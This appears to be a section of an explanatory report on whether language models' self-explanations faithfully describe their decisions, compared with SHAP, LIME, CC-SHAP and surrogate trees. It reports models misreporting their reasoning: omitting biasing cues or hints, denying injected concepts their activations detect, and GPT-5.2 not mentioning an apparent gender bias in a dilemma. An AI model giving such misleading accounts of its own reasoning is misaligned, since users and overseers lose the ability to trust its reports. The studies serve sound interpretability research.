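Sarkar considers it "theoretically impossible" for an explanation to reflect information the model can't access. He also cites studies in which models misrepresented the reasons for their outputs, but his conclusion doesn't depend on them. The argument is therefore unusually strong if its premises are true, though each is open to question.

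### Whether an explanation needs access

A person can describe a model correctly without examining it. Suppose a clerk who has never seen the loan model guesses that the applicant got 0.9 because of her high income and low debt. The guess is right, so it is faithful, but Sarkar would still not count it as an explanation.

There is good reason to ask for more than accuracy from an explanation, because a correct guess doesn't change when the model does. A clerk who guesses that a lender's model uses income and debt would go on citing them even if the lender switched to a model that used only credit history. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore lists grounding as a separate requirement for a model's reports about itself. A report is grounded if it depends causally on what it describes, so that a different internal state would have led to a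 different report. A language model that learned during training to call itself "a transformer-based language model" gives an accurate report that isn't grounded.

Nobody can tell from the text alone whether an explanation is accurate. Grounding matters because it gives a reader some reason to expect accuracy. A good record in tests would also give a reason, even if nobody knew how the model produced accurate explanations. Requiring access is therefore too strict if the aim is to decide which explanations to trust.

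### What the model can draw on

Sarkar says that a true explanation would refer to the training data, parameters or activations involved in producing the output. Parameters are the numbers a network learns during training, and activations are the numbers it computes in its layers as it processes a particular input. When a language model explains its answer, it uses the same parameters that produced the answer. If the explanation comes in the same conversation, the model can also use activations from the earlier text.

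A language model can use these numbers without being able to describe them, just as people think with neurons they can't describe. But the information is accessible in principle, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model can report any of it.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by altering a model's activations and checking whether its reports changed. To find the pattern for "all caps", he recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

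In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. So its account of an earlier output depended on activations that preceded that output, a kind of access that Sarkar's argument rules out.

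Noticing one concept that a researcher has injected is much simpler than tracing how 21 loan facts combined to produce a probability. Lindsey calls even this simpler ability "highly unreliable" and says that failures remain the norm. When a model does name the right concept, it may still invent other details, such as that the injected thought felt "overly intense".

A model's reply can also deny something that is detectable in its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage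 points. The model therefore had some access to the injected concepts even when its replies denied them, and a user who asked an ordinary question would have got the wrong answer.

Written reasoning is a more obvious source of information. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a later explanation can draw on those steps. If the steps helped to produce the answer, they are part of the process that Sarkar says the model can't access. Lindsey wouldn't count using them as introspection, because anyone could read the same text. That distinction doesn't matter to a refused applicant, but she needs the written steps to include whatever decided her case.

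### Tests for missing causes

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for explanations that leave out a cause. The tester adds a biasing cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. If the model switches to X without mentioning the professor, its explanation omits something that changed the answer. The test exposed many unfaithful explanations in the models of the time. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with hints on reasoning models, which write out their steps, and found that the models sometimes used a hint without mentioning it.

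The cue test has since become less informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that it relies on a weakness that disappears as models improve. They say in an online summary that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model ignores the professor, the test can't show whether it would have mentioned him if he had influenced it. The newer results therefore don't show that explanations have become faithful, and the older ones can't be used to estimate how often current models leave out causes.

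In 2025, Anthropic compared a model's account of how it added numbers with the steps inside the model. Lindsey cites this research as evidence that models can misdescribe how they calculate. For example, a model could say it added numbers column by column, which is a valid method, when it had actually added them another way.

Other tests check an explanation against the model's later behaviour, for example by removing the words that the explanation lists as important. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used such tests in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. When models judged whether a text was positive or negative, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when it gave counterfactuals, which change the text so that the answer changes, Mistral's when it listed important words, and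 Falcon 40B's when it removed them. The results justify their advice not to trust self-explanations in general, but also suggest that a user might find a type of explanation that works for a particular model and task.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. A model may still classify a review as positive after someone removes every word that expresses a feeling, because it relies on patterns it learned from similar texts. It may also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, or give different answers to the same prompt. These objections also apply to SHAP, which likewise replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes. They are a reason to repeat the tests and use realistic inputs rather than abandon them, because without any test of behaviour, readers could judge an explanation only by its plausibility.

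### Training models to report on themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has any information about its own behaviour that another model couldn't learn by observing it. They fine-tuned Llama 70B (trained it further on new examples) to predict properties of its own answers without first writing them, such as whether an answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. They then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama.

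On sets of questions kept out of training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, while Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from inherent differences between two models rather than from introspection. Models trained on different data may have difficulty learning to predict each other's behaviour. A further experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without training it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions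 then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Even if this is introspection, it shows only what the model would do, not why. A model could compute its answer internally and then read off the second character of that answer. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism, and it would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story. They also acknowledge that anyone who wants to know what a model would do can just run it.

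One of their tests came closer to asking about causes. Llama had to predict whether it would change its answer under pressure, for example when a user replied "Are you sure?" It was correct 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5%. Llama therefore had no advantage in predicting how this outside influence would affect its own answers.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about reasons more directly. They invented 100 characters, each with a different type of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights, and because the weights were random, the models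 could not guess them from common sense.

The researchers then used each model's choices between new options to estimate how heavily it actually weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each one.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| original model's reports, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
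| after learning the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| after also learning to report weights correctly | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row comes from characters whose weights had not appeared in the training on reports. That training also helped with new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

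A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, because the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. At a correlation of 0.75, they account for 56%. A lender could not use such reports to tell an applicant exactly how much her debt counted, though they would often get the main factors right.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. When the models learned to choose in a certain way, they may also have learned to describe themselves that way, without inspecting what happens inside them. For a user who wants accurate reports, the mechanism matters mainly because it affects whether the accuracy will carry over to other tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that recent models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that performance doesn't simply transfer from one task or model to another.

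These experiments show that a model's text can sometimes reflect its internal states. They don't show that a model will explain its loan decision accurately without being trained to do so. Most of them used models from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well later models would do.

### What SHAP has access to

If an explanation must refer to parameters, activations or training data, most versions of SHAP don't qualify either. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they would work the same way if a person were producing the outputs.

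TreeSHAP uses a tree's structure, but its interventional version gives the same values when the lender rearranges the tree, even though the steps behind many predictions change. Sarkar also describes explanations such as SHAP as grounded in a model's "processes and behaviour", but only the "behaviour" part applies to SHAP.

A formula determines how SHAP values depend on the model's outputs, and anyone who can run the model can repeat the calculation. A language model's account of itself may closely match its outputs, but no formula connects the two, so someone has to test whether they match.

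Sarkar's argument is more convincing in this weaker form. A SHAP value has a known relation to the model's behaviour, while a self-explanation has no guaranteed one. That known relation may not be what a person cares about, since SHAP values can fail to show how the output would respond to a change in the input. But the weaker argument still places the burden of proof on anyone who relies on a self-explanation.

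### Predicting a model from its explanations

The study by Mayne and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to meet that burden. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a language model approves an applicant and gives her low debt as the reason, an observer might expect it to refuse a similar applicant with high debt, and can check by running the model on that case.

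The study tested 18 models released in 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In every dataset except the moral dilemmas, which needed a different procedure, the two questions in a pair described real cases that differed in at most two features.

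The model under test answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second question, once with the explanation and once without it. In both conditions, they saw the model's first answer. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. The explanations therefore removed 9.55 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, a gain of 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made prediction worse.

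All 18 models had positive overall scores, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Scores varied more between datasets, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Some models scored below zero on the dilemmas, including one Gemma model at −30.4%.

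Inconsistent answers from the models explain only part of the remaining error. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models the same questions repeatedly to estimate the best score any explanation could achieve. For the largest Qwen model, the estimated limit was 77.8%, but the actual score was 35.6%.

The gain also depends on which model makes the predictions. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest predictor, improved by 4.8 percentage points with explanations, while Qwen3-32B improved by 11.9. Without explanations, all five predictors predicted too often that the answer would change. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18.2%. Some of the benefit may come from making the first answer seem less likely to change, rather than from revealing how the model decided.

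#### Whose explanation it is

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model has special knowledge of itself by replacing its explanations with ones from models that had given the same answer but belonged to other families. They used the top three models in each family.

| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
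|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One case shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its answers better than another model's explanation does. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The second question described someone with more education and a longer time at the company, and the models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they had the other model's.

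The advantage appears in every family, but it is small, since 88% to 95% of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. An outsider who saw the question and the answer could therefore have supplied most of what helped the predictors. The explanations can still be useful for prediction, because models may often decide for similar reasons, but the overall gain of 11% to 37% doesn't measure models' self-knowledge.

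The source of the advantage is also uncertain. The Gemma models don't write out reasoning before answering, so their advantage can't come from rereading it. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models may be introspecting, or may have learned facts about themselves in training, for instance because information about its own abilities helps a model plan long tasks. In the second case, the explanations would be like the clerk's lucky guess, but correct more often than chance.

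Mayne and colleagues compare a model's self-explanations with other models' explanations. They mention SHAP and LIME as methods with a similar aim, but they don't give the predictors SHAP values, so their results can't show whether a self-explanation is a better guide than a table of attributions.

#### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and around 7% for most of the leading models. The count can include cases that the predictors would also have gotten wrong without the explanation, so some may reflect difficult questions rather than harmful explanations.

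In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. The men died both times, but GPT-5.2 hadn't mentioned gender when explaining its first choice.

The wider results don't suggest that cases like this, where a model seems to be hiding a bias, are typical. In the income dataset, explanations were more likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer dataset, a difference in radiation therapy raised the rate of highly misleading explanations by 83%. Models seem to have trouble explaining how they use relevant facts, which matters for an applicant even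 if no discrimination is involved.

The study tested only questions with two possible answers, in settings where the models had no obvious reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues also stress that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A lender that must explain every refusal correctly couldn't rely on an explanation just because most explanations help.

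### Self-explanations as arguments

Sarkar thinks asking language models for this kind of text can still help people reflect on an output, as long as nobody presents the text as an account of the mechanism. He suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should reply that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. He also notes that people often don't need to know the mechanism. Someone who asks a language model for a spreadsheet formula usually wants to know what the formula does, and a description of the formula can be correct whatever went on inside the model.

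Herrewijnen and colleagues take a similar position. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially useful for deciding what to do. They repeat Sarkar's point about access and add two reasons to doubt faithfulness. Asking for an explanation can change the decision, and models tend to generate what users want to hear, which makes a false explanation more persuasive. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that a model supply arguments and leave the decision to a person. In medicine, for example, it could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Several models could also contribute competing arguments.

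They also say that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to conflict with acting on explanations that may be unfaithful. There is no conflict if the action doesn't depend on how the model works. For example, a doctor can check the model's evidence for a diagnosis against the patient's records and the medical literature. The argument for the diagnosis is as good as that evidence, even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

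Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her debt led to the refusal of her loan. If she pays off the debt to get the loan, she is relying on a claim about the model. Evidence about the risks of debt cannot show that this claim is true. The lender can test it before she spends the money by running the model again with a lower debt and everything else unchanged.

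## SHAP and surrogate trees applied to language models

A lender can test one claim about a language model by changing one fact in the prompt and running the model again. SHAP and surrogate trees extend this test to all the facts in the prompt. But the analyst first has to decide how to divide the prompt into features and, often, how to turn the reply into a number.

### Choosing the features and the score

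Suppose a lender sends a language model this prompt: "Income: high. Debt: not low. Credit history: short. Should we approve the loan?" If the analyst treats the three fields as features, there are eight combinations to test. Treating each of the 13 words as a feature raises that to 8,192.

For longer documents, the analyst can group words into passages. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies fixed-baseline Shapley values to language models that read financial text, suggests this kind of grouping to reduce computation. A 300-word letter divided into six passages has only 64 combinations, but the result can't show which sentence in a passage mattered.

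The analyst also has to decide what replaces a removed feature. Deleting "not" from the prompt above would change the stated debt to low instead of hiding it. Deleting "short" would leave a field with no value, and the model might infer a value or treat the gap as a warning sign. Some researchers replace each hidden word with a marker, which has the same problem unless the model was trained to treat the marker as missing text. Replacing a whole field with another applicant's value keeps the prompt readable, but this is the marginal rule, so it can create applicants who could not exist.

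Finally, SHAP needs a number to divide among the features. There are several ways to get one from a reply:

| What the analyst scores | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| a probability that the model writes in its reply | the reply | models tend to write round numbers |
| the probability the network assigns to one answer, such as "approve" | the network's token probabilities | ignores the rest of the reply |
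| the probability of the original reply, word for word | the network's token probabilities | a reworded reply with the same meaning counts as a change |
| the similarity between the new reply and the original | both replies | depends on how the analyst measures similarity |

Companies that offer a model only through an online service often don't reveal its token probabilities, which rules out the two middle options.

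### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes pieces of a prompt and scores how similar the model's new reply is to its reply to the full prompt. The score compares the words in the two replies, giving more weight to rarer words.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. If every word had equal weight, "The loan should be approved" would have a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 to "The loan should not be approved" and 0 to "Yes, I would lend to her." An analyst who wants to explain the decision should therefore score the decision itself rather than its wording.

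The program calculates the attributions by leaving out each piece of the prompt in turn and also testing a random sample of other combinations. A piece's score is the average similarity for prompts with it minus the average for prompts without it. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call the results Shapley values, but the calculation doesn't use Shapley's weights.

The difference can be large when the sample is small. Suppose we apply the method to the loan model's expected outputs for the applicant with a high income, low debt and a short history, using only the combinations that leave out one feature. It gives +0.30 to income, 0 to debt and −0.30 to history, whereas the SHAP values are +0.30, +0.15 and −0.05. The short history appears to lower the output as much as the high income raises it, although leaving out the history doesn't change the output.

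Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that larger samples were more accurate than the smallest ones only once the program tried about 40% of all combinations. For a 20-word prompt, that would take about 420,000 replies.

The TokenSHAP paper inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the method gave them less importance than the original words. The gap in average importance was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should produce almost no gap, so the test seems too noisy to show much.

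*llmSHAP* (2025) proves that random variation in a model's replies can stop the attributions from adding up to the total they are meant to divide. Storing one reply for each combination and reusing it restores the sum, but a word that the model ignores can still get credit if the stored replies with and without it happen to differ. Averaging several replies for each combination would reduce this error but require more model calls.

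### What SHAP costs

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, calculated the cost of SHAP for a prompt made of table fields. They used permutation sampling, replaced each removed value with values from five background points, and scored the probability that the model wrote in its reply. For 21 loan features and four permutations, they estimate:

calls per case ≈ 4 permutations × (21 + 1) steps × 5 background points = 440

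Explaining 250 loans therefore takes about 110,000 calls. The total for four models and three datasets was about 1.32 million calls. They estimated that KernelSHAP would have needed about 2,205 calls per case.

The figure of 440 may be too low. The paper also gives a rule of about two evaluations per feature in each permutation for the SHAP package, which would mean about 840 calls per case.

At one second per call, 440 consecutive calls take more than seven minutes. This might be acceptable for a disputed refusal, but it would be slow to do for every applicant. A self-explanation requires at most one extra reply, so a lender has a strong incentive to use one if it is accurate enough.

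### The financial experiments

AlMarri and colleagues used these SHAP values to check what language models wrote about their features. They tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks:

- whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year
- whether a borrower would repay a loan in full
- whether a Hong Kong finance worker's licence would lapse within a month

For each numerical feature, they calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values across 250 cases. A correlation above 0.1 counted as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as a negative effect, and anything in between as neutral. In separate prompts, they gave the model each feature's name and asked whether the feature's impact on the task would be positive, negative or neutral. One version of this prompt also asked for a reason.

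The table shows the share of features for which the model's answer matched the direction SHAP found. The columns for the three tasks show results from the prompt that included a request for a reason.

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) | Average with a reason | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 65% | 67% | 40% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 30% | 58% | 53% | 47% | 46% |
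| Mistral (7B) | 20% | 58% | 33% | 37% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 30% | 25% | 33% | 29% | 25% |

Guessing at random among three answers would match 33% of the time. Asking for a reason raised the number of matches from 69 to 78 out of 188 (37% to 41%), although agreement fell in four of the 12 combinations of model and task. The models also gave the wrong direction for many of the features that influenced their predictions most.

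AlMarri and colleagues conclude that language models used without task-specific training or examples cannot identify a feature's impact on classification. That conclusion is too strong even for the models they tested, because Gemma matched SHAP on 27 of 47 features, well above the 16 or so expected from guessing. The samples for individual tasks are small. On the loan task, Gemma matched SHAP on eight of 12 features, and the 95% confidence interval for that match rate is about 35% to 90%.

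#### What the models were asked

A more serious problem is that the models had to forecast a feature's general impact on the task rather than explain their own predictions. The prompt included no case or prediction, so a model could correctly answer that a long credit history usually goes with repayment even if its own predictions followed a different pattern.

The word "positive" was also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class was bankruptcy, so a feature had a positive impact if it made bankruptcy more likely. A model that wrote "positive" for high profits because they were good for the company would have been marked wrong. The licence task had the same ambiguity, but the loan task didn't, because its positive class was full repayment. With reasons, the models together matched SHAP on 52% of the loan features, compared with 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. The ambiguity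 may explain the lower scores, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and Gemma did almost equally well on loans and bankruptcy.

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on associations with words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "profit". They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. If the predictions changed, the names would be influencing the decisions, not only the descriptions of them.

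#### How reliable the SHAP directions were

With only four permutations and five background points, the SHAP values for a single case were rough estimates. Using 250 cases averages out some of this noise, so the direction of a strong effect is probably right, but weak effects are less certain. If a feature had no relationship with its SHAP values, the correlation would still fall outside the neutral range by chance about 11% of the time. More cases wouldn't correct errors from poorly chosen background points, and AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice could change the attributions.

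The models also predicted poorly. Their average AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, and on the licence task, Llama and Qwen scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A model whose outputs barely depend on the facts may not follow any clear rule it could describe, though low accuracy doesn't excuse a false description.

Some effects were weak in AlMarri and colleagues' other study, which used the LendingClub loan records. The average size of a SHAP value for the number of open credit accounts was 0.018 for LightGBM but only 0.001 for Qwen. The study compared self-reports with SHAP for only two features, and its descriptions of the results conflict. One passage says that the self-reports and SHAP often fail to align, and another says that they often align.

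Both studies also compared the language models' SHAP values with LightGBM's. In the larger study, the two sets of values agreed on the direction of only 55% to 60% of features on average. This doesn't make either set wrong, because models can use the same feature differently. In the LendingClub study, for instance, a higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered the language models'. Lenders usually charge higher interest on loans with worse grades, so grade and interest rate carry much of the same information. A model that uses both may therefore give one of them a surprising direction.

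The experiments show that a lender shouldn't assume a small language model's general description of a feature matches how that feature affects the model's predictions. They provide little evidence about whether a larger model could explain a particular refusal. A better test would show the model its own prediction for an applicant, ask which facts raised or lowered it, and compare the answer with carefully estimated SHAP values and with reruns that change one fact.

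### An early comparison with LIME

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's explanations of its individual outputs. They gave it 100 sentences from film reviews and asked it to classify each as positive or negative, state its confidence and score the importance of every word. They compared these scores with those from LIME and occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and measures the change in the model's output.

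One test deleted the words each explanation ranked highest and measured how far ChatGPT's stated score fell. When ChatGPT answered before explaining, the score fell by an average of 0.27 for both self-explanations and LIME, and by 0.20 for occlusion. The methods often disagreed about which words mattered, but none was clearly best across all the tests. LIME needed an average of 183 extra calls and about 20 minutes per sentence.

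The tie could mean that ChatGPT's explanations were as good as LIME's, or that the tests couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. ChatGPT usually gave round scores such as 0.8 or 0.9, and deleting a single word often left the score unchanged. When ChatGPT explained before answering, 82.6% of words had an occlusion value of exactly zero. ChatGPT still gave one very positive sentence a score of 0.8 after the researchers deleted every word of praise.

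AlMarri and colleagues also scored probabilities that the models wrote out. If a model rounds to the nearest 0.05, a fact that should move the probability by 0.01 will usually appear to have no effect and occasionally a large one. Analysts can avoid this problem by using token probabilities when they are available.

Asking for an explanation also changed the predictions. ChatGPT classified 92% of sentences correctly when asked only for an answer, 88% when it answered and then explained, and 85% when it explained first. Huang and colleagues therefore used the same prompt for LIME and occlusion as for the self-explanation, because changing the prompt would in effect have changed the model.

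### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use SHAP to compare an answer with its explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, tests whether the two depend on the same parts of the prompt:

1. Compute how much each input token contributes to the answer.
2. Compute how much each input token contributes to every token of the explanation, and average the results.
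3. Express both sets of contributions as shares, so that their overall sizes don't matter.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets, which is 1 if they match exactly and can fall to −1.

For the loan applicant, the SHAP values of +0.30, +0.15 and −0.05 become shares of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. If the explanation depends on income, debt and history with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.93. If the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 instead, the explanation depends mostly on her history and the similarity falls to 0.27.

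Parcalabescu and Frank applied the measure to 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. On three of the tasks, the average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25, so the answers and explanations mostly depended on different parts of the prompt. Models trained to follow instructions usually scored higher than their base versions, but larger models didn't score consistently higher than smaller ones. Each example took about four minutes.

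Parcalabescu and Frank say that their measure, like the earlier tests they compared it with, captures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The same words can influence an answer and an explanation through different processes inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank still treat similar contributions to the answer and the explanation as necessary for a faithful explanation.

That condition is doubtful. Suppose a model's answer doesn't depend on an applicant's credit history, and its explanation correctly says so. The model has to use the words "credit history" to write that sentence, so an accurate explanation would lower the score. An explanation could also depend on the applicant's income while falsely saying that income counted against her. CC-SHAP measures which words influenced the explanation, not whether its claims are true. A low score is a reason to investigate, but neither a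 high nor a low score shows whether the explanation is faithful.

### Training for consistency

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced SHAP with LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients, which reduced the computation enough to run the comparison on large datasets. They collected about 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from two Llama models, with five explanations for most answers, or about 428,000 explanations in total. They mainly used the correlation between the rankings of the input tokens instead of cosine similarity.

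Explanations of the same answer varied widely. On one dataset of common-sense questions, the larger model's average rank correlation under LIME was 0.05 for the worst of five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Explanations of correct answers were about as consistent as explanations of wrong ones, so consistency is of little use for spotting errors.

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of explanations, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, to produce more like the high-scoring one. On the same dataset, the larger model's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Training only on the high-scoring explanations lowered it to 0.11. The gains from paired training carried over to other sets of questions, and the training barely affected accuracy.

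The gains didn't carry over between attribution methods, so a model trained to be consistent under LIME was not generally more consistent under Integrated Gradients. The two methods also ranked the five explanations differently, with the same one ranked first about 20% of the time and about 60% overlap in the top three. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures on average, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

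A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that explanations have become more faithful in general. A lender would still need to test whether the trained model's explanations help an observer predict its decisions, as Mayne and colleagues did for ordinary self-explanations.

### Surrogate trees for a language model

If a prompt contains only table fields, an analyst can build a surrogate tree as for any other black box. With TREPAN's settings of 1,000 inputs per test and 15 tests, this would take roughly 15,000 calls to the language model. By AlMarri and colleagues' estimate, SHAP needs about that many calls for 34 applicants.

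Randomness in a language model's replies limits how closely a surrogate tree can match it. If the model approves an applicant 90% of the time, a tree that always predicts approval will still disagree with it in one run out of ten. The analyst should measure how often the model gives the same answer to the same input before attributing a mismatch to the tree.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use trees to explain a model's response to one long text. Their method has four steps:

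1. Make many copies of the text, hiding a random selection of words or sentences in each.
2. Run the language model on each copy and record a score, such as how probable the original answer still is.
3. Fit a gradient-boosted tree ensemble that predicts the score from which pieces are visible.
4. Extract the strongest effects of single pieces and of combinations from the ensemble.

Trees suit this task because the interactions tend to be nested. When three words mattered together, the smaller groups among them usually mattered too. In Butler and colleagues' checks on two tasks, dropping one piece from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. A tree can find such patterns by testing one piece after another.

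This structure lets ProxySPEX run the model far fewer times. An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among 100 features, and ProxySPEX reached similar fidelity with about a tenth as many. Longer texts still require many runs. In the main experiments, a 256-word text required between about 4,100 and 16,400.

Butler and colleagues measured fidelity with R² on 1,000 more copies of each text. By this measure, their surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive formula. On two of the four test sets, 8-billion-parameter Llama models answered questions about passages. The other two were for a small text classifier and a model that matches images with captions.

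The surrogate is a tree ensemble, so nobody could read it as a decision path. Users instead get a list of important words and word combinations. In the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked, about 200 effects were enough to keep the ensemble's fidelity. The trees' tests refer to positions in one particular text, such as whether the seventeenth word is visible, so the ensemble can't show how the model would respond to another document.

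Open-ended replies are even harder to explain with a tree, because each leaf holds a class or a number rather than new text. In the question-answering experiments, the trees predicted how probable the original answer remained after some of the text was hidden, not what the model would write instead. If a language model writes refusal letters to applicants, an analyst could label each letter by whether it cites debt and fit a tree to the labels. The tree might show which applicants get that reason, but it would not explain the rest of the letter.

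Free-text input causes a similar problem. A test for the word "debt" treats "I have no debt" and "I am deep in debt" alike. The analyst could use another language model to turn each application into fields such as "debt: low", which a tree can test. But the tree would then depend on how that model filled in the fields, and would miss anything in the text that affected the decision but had no field.

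## What people and the law can do with these explanations

An accurate explanation doesn't always help the person who reads it. A doctor may misread a SHAP chart, or read it correctly and still accept a wrong prediction. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, increase their trust in it, or lead to better decisions. An explanation that succeeds on one of these tests may fail on the others.

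### Understanding the model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how well people understood a model by asking them to predict its outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one test, students saw 16 cases with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. Next, they saw the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In another test, students predicted the network's output for an altered version of a case they had seen.

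On the census data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Average accuracy before any explanations was 71%. On the film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1 point, which could easily be chance. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Hase and Bansal did not test SHAP, so their study is only indirect evidence about it.

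People who build models can also misread SHAP. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about SHAP and a tool that charts additive models. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

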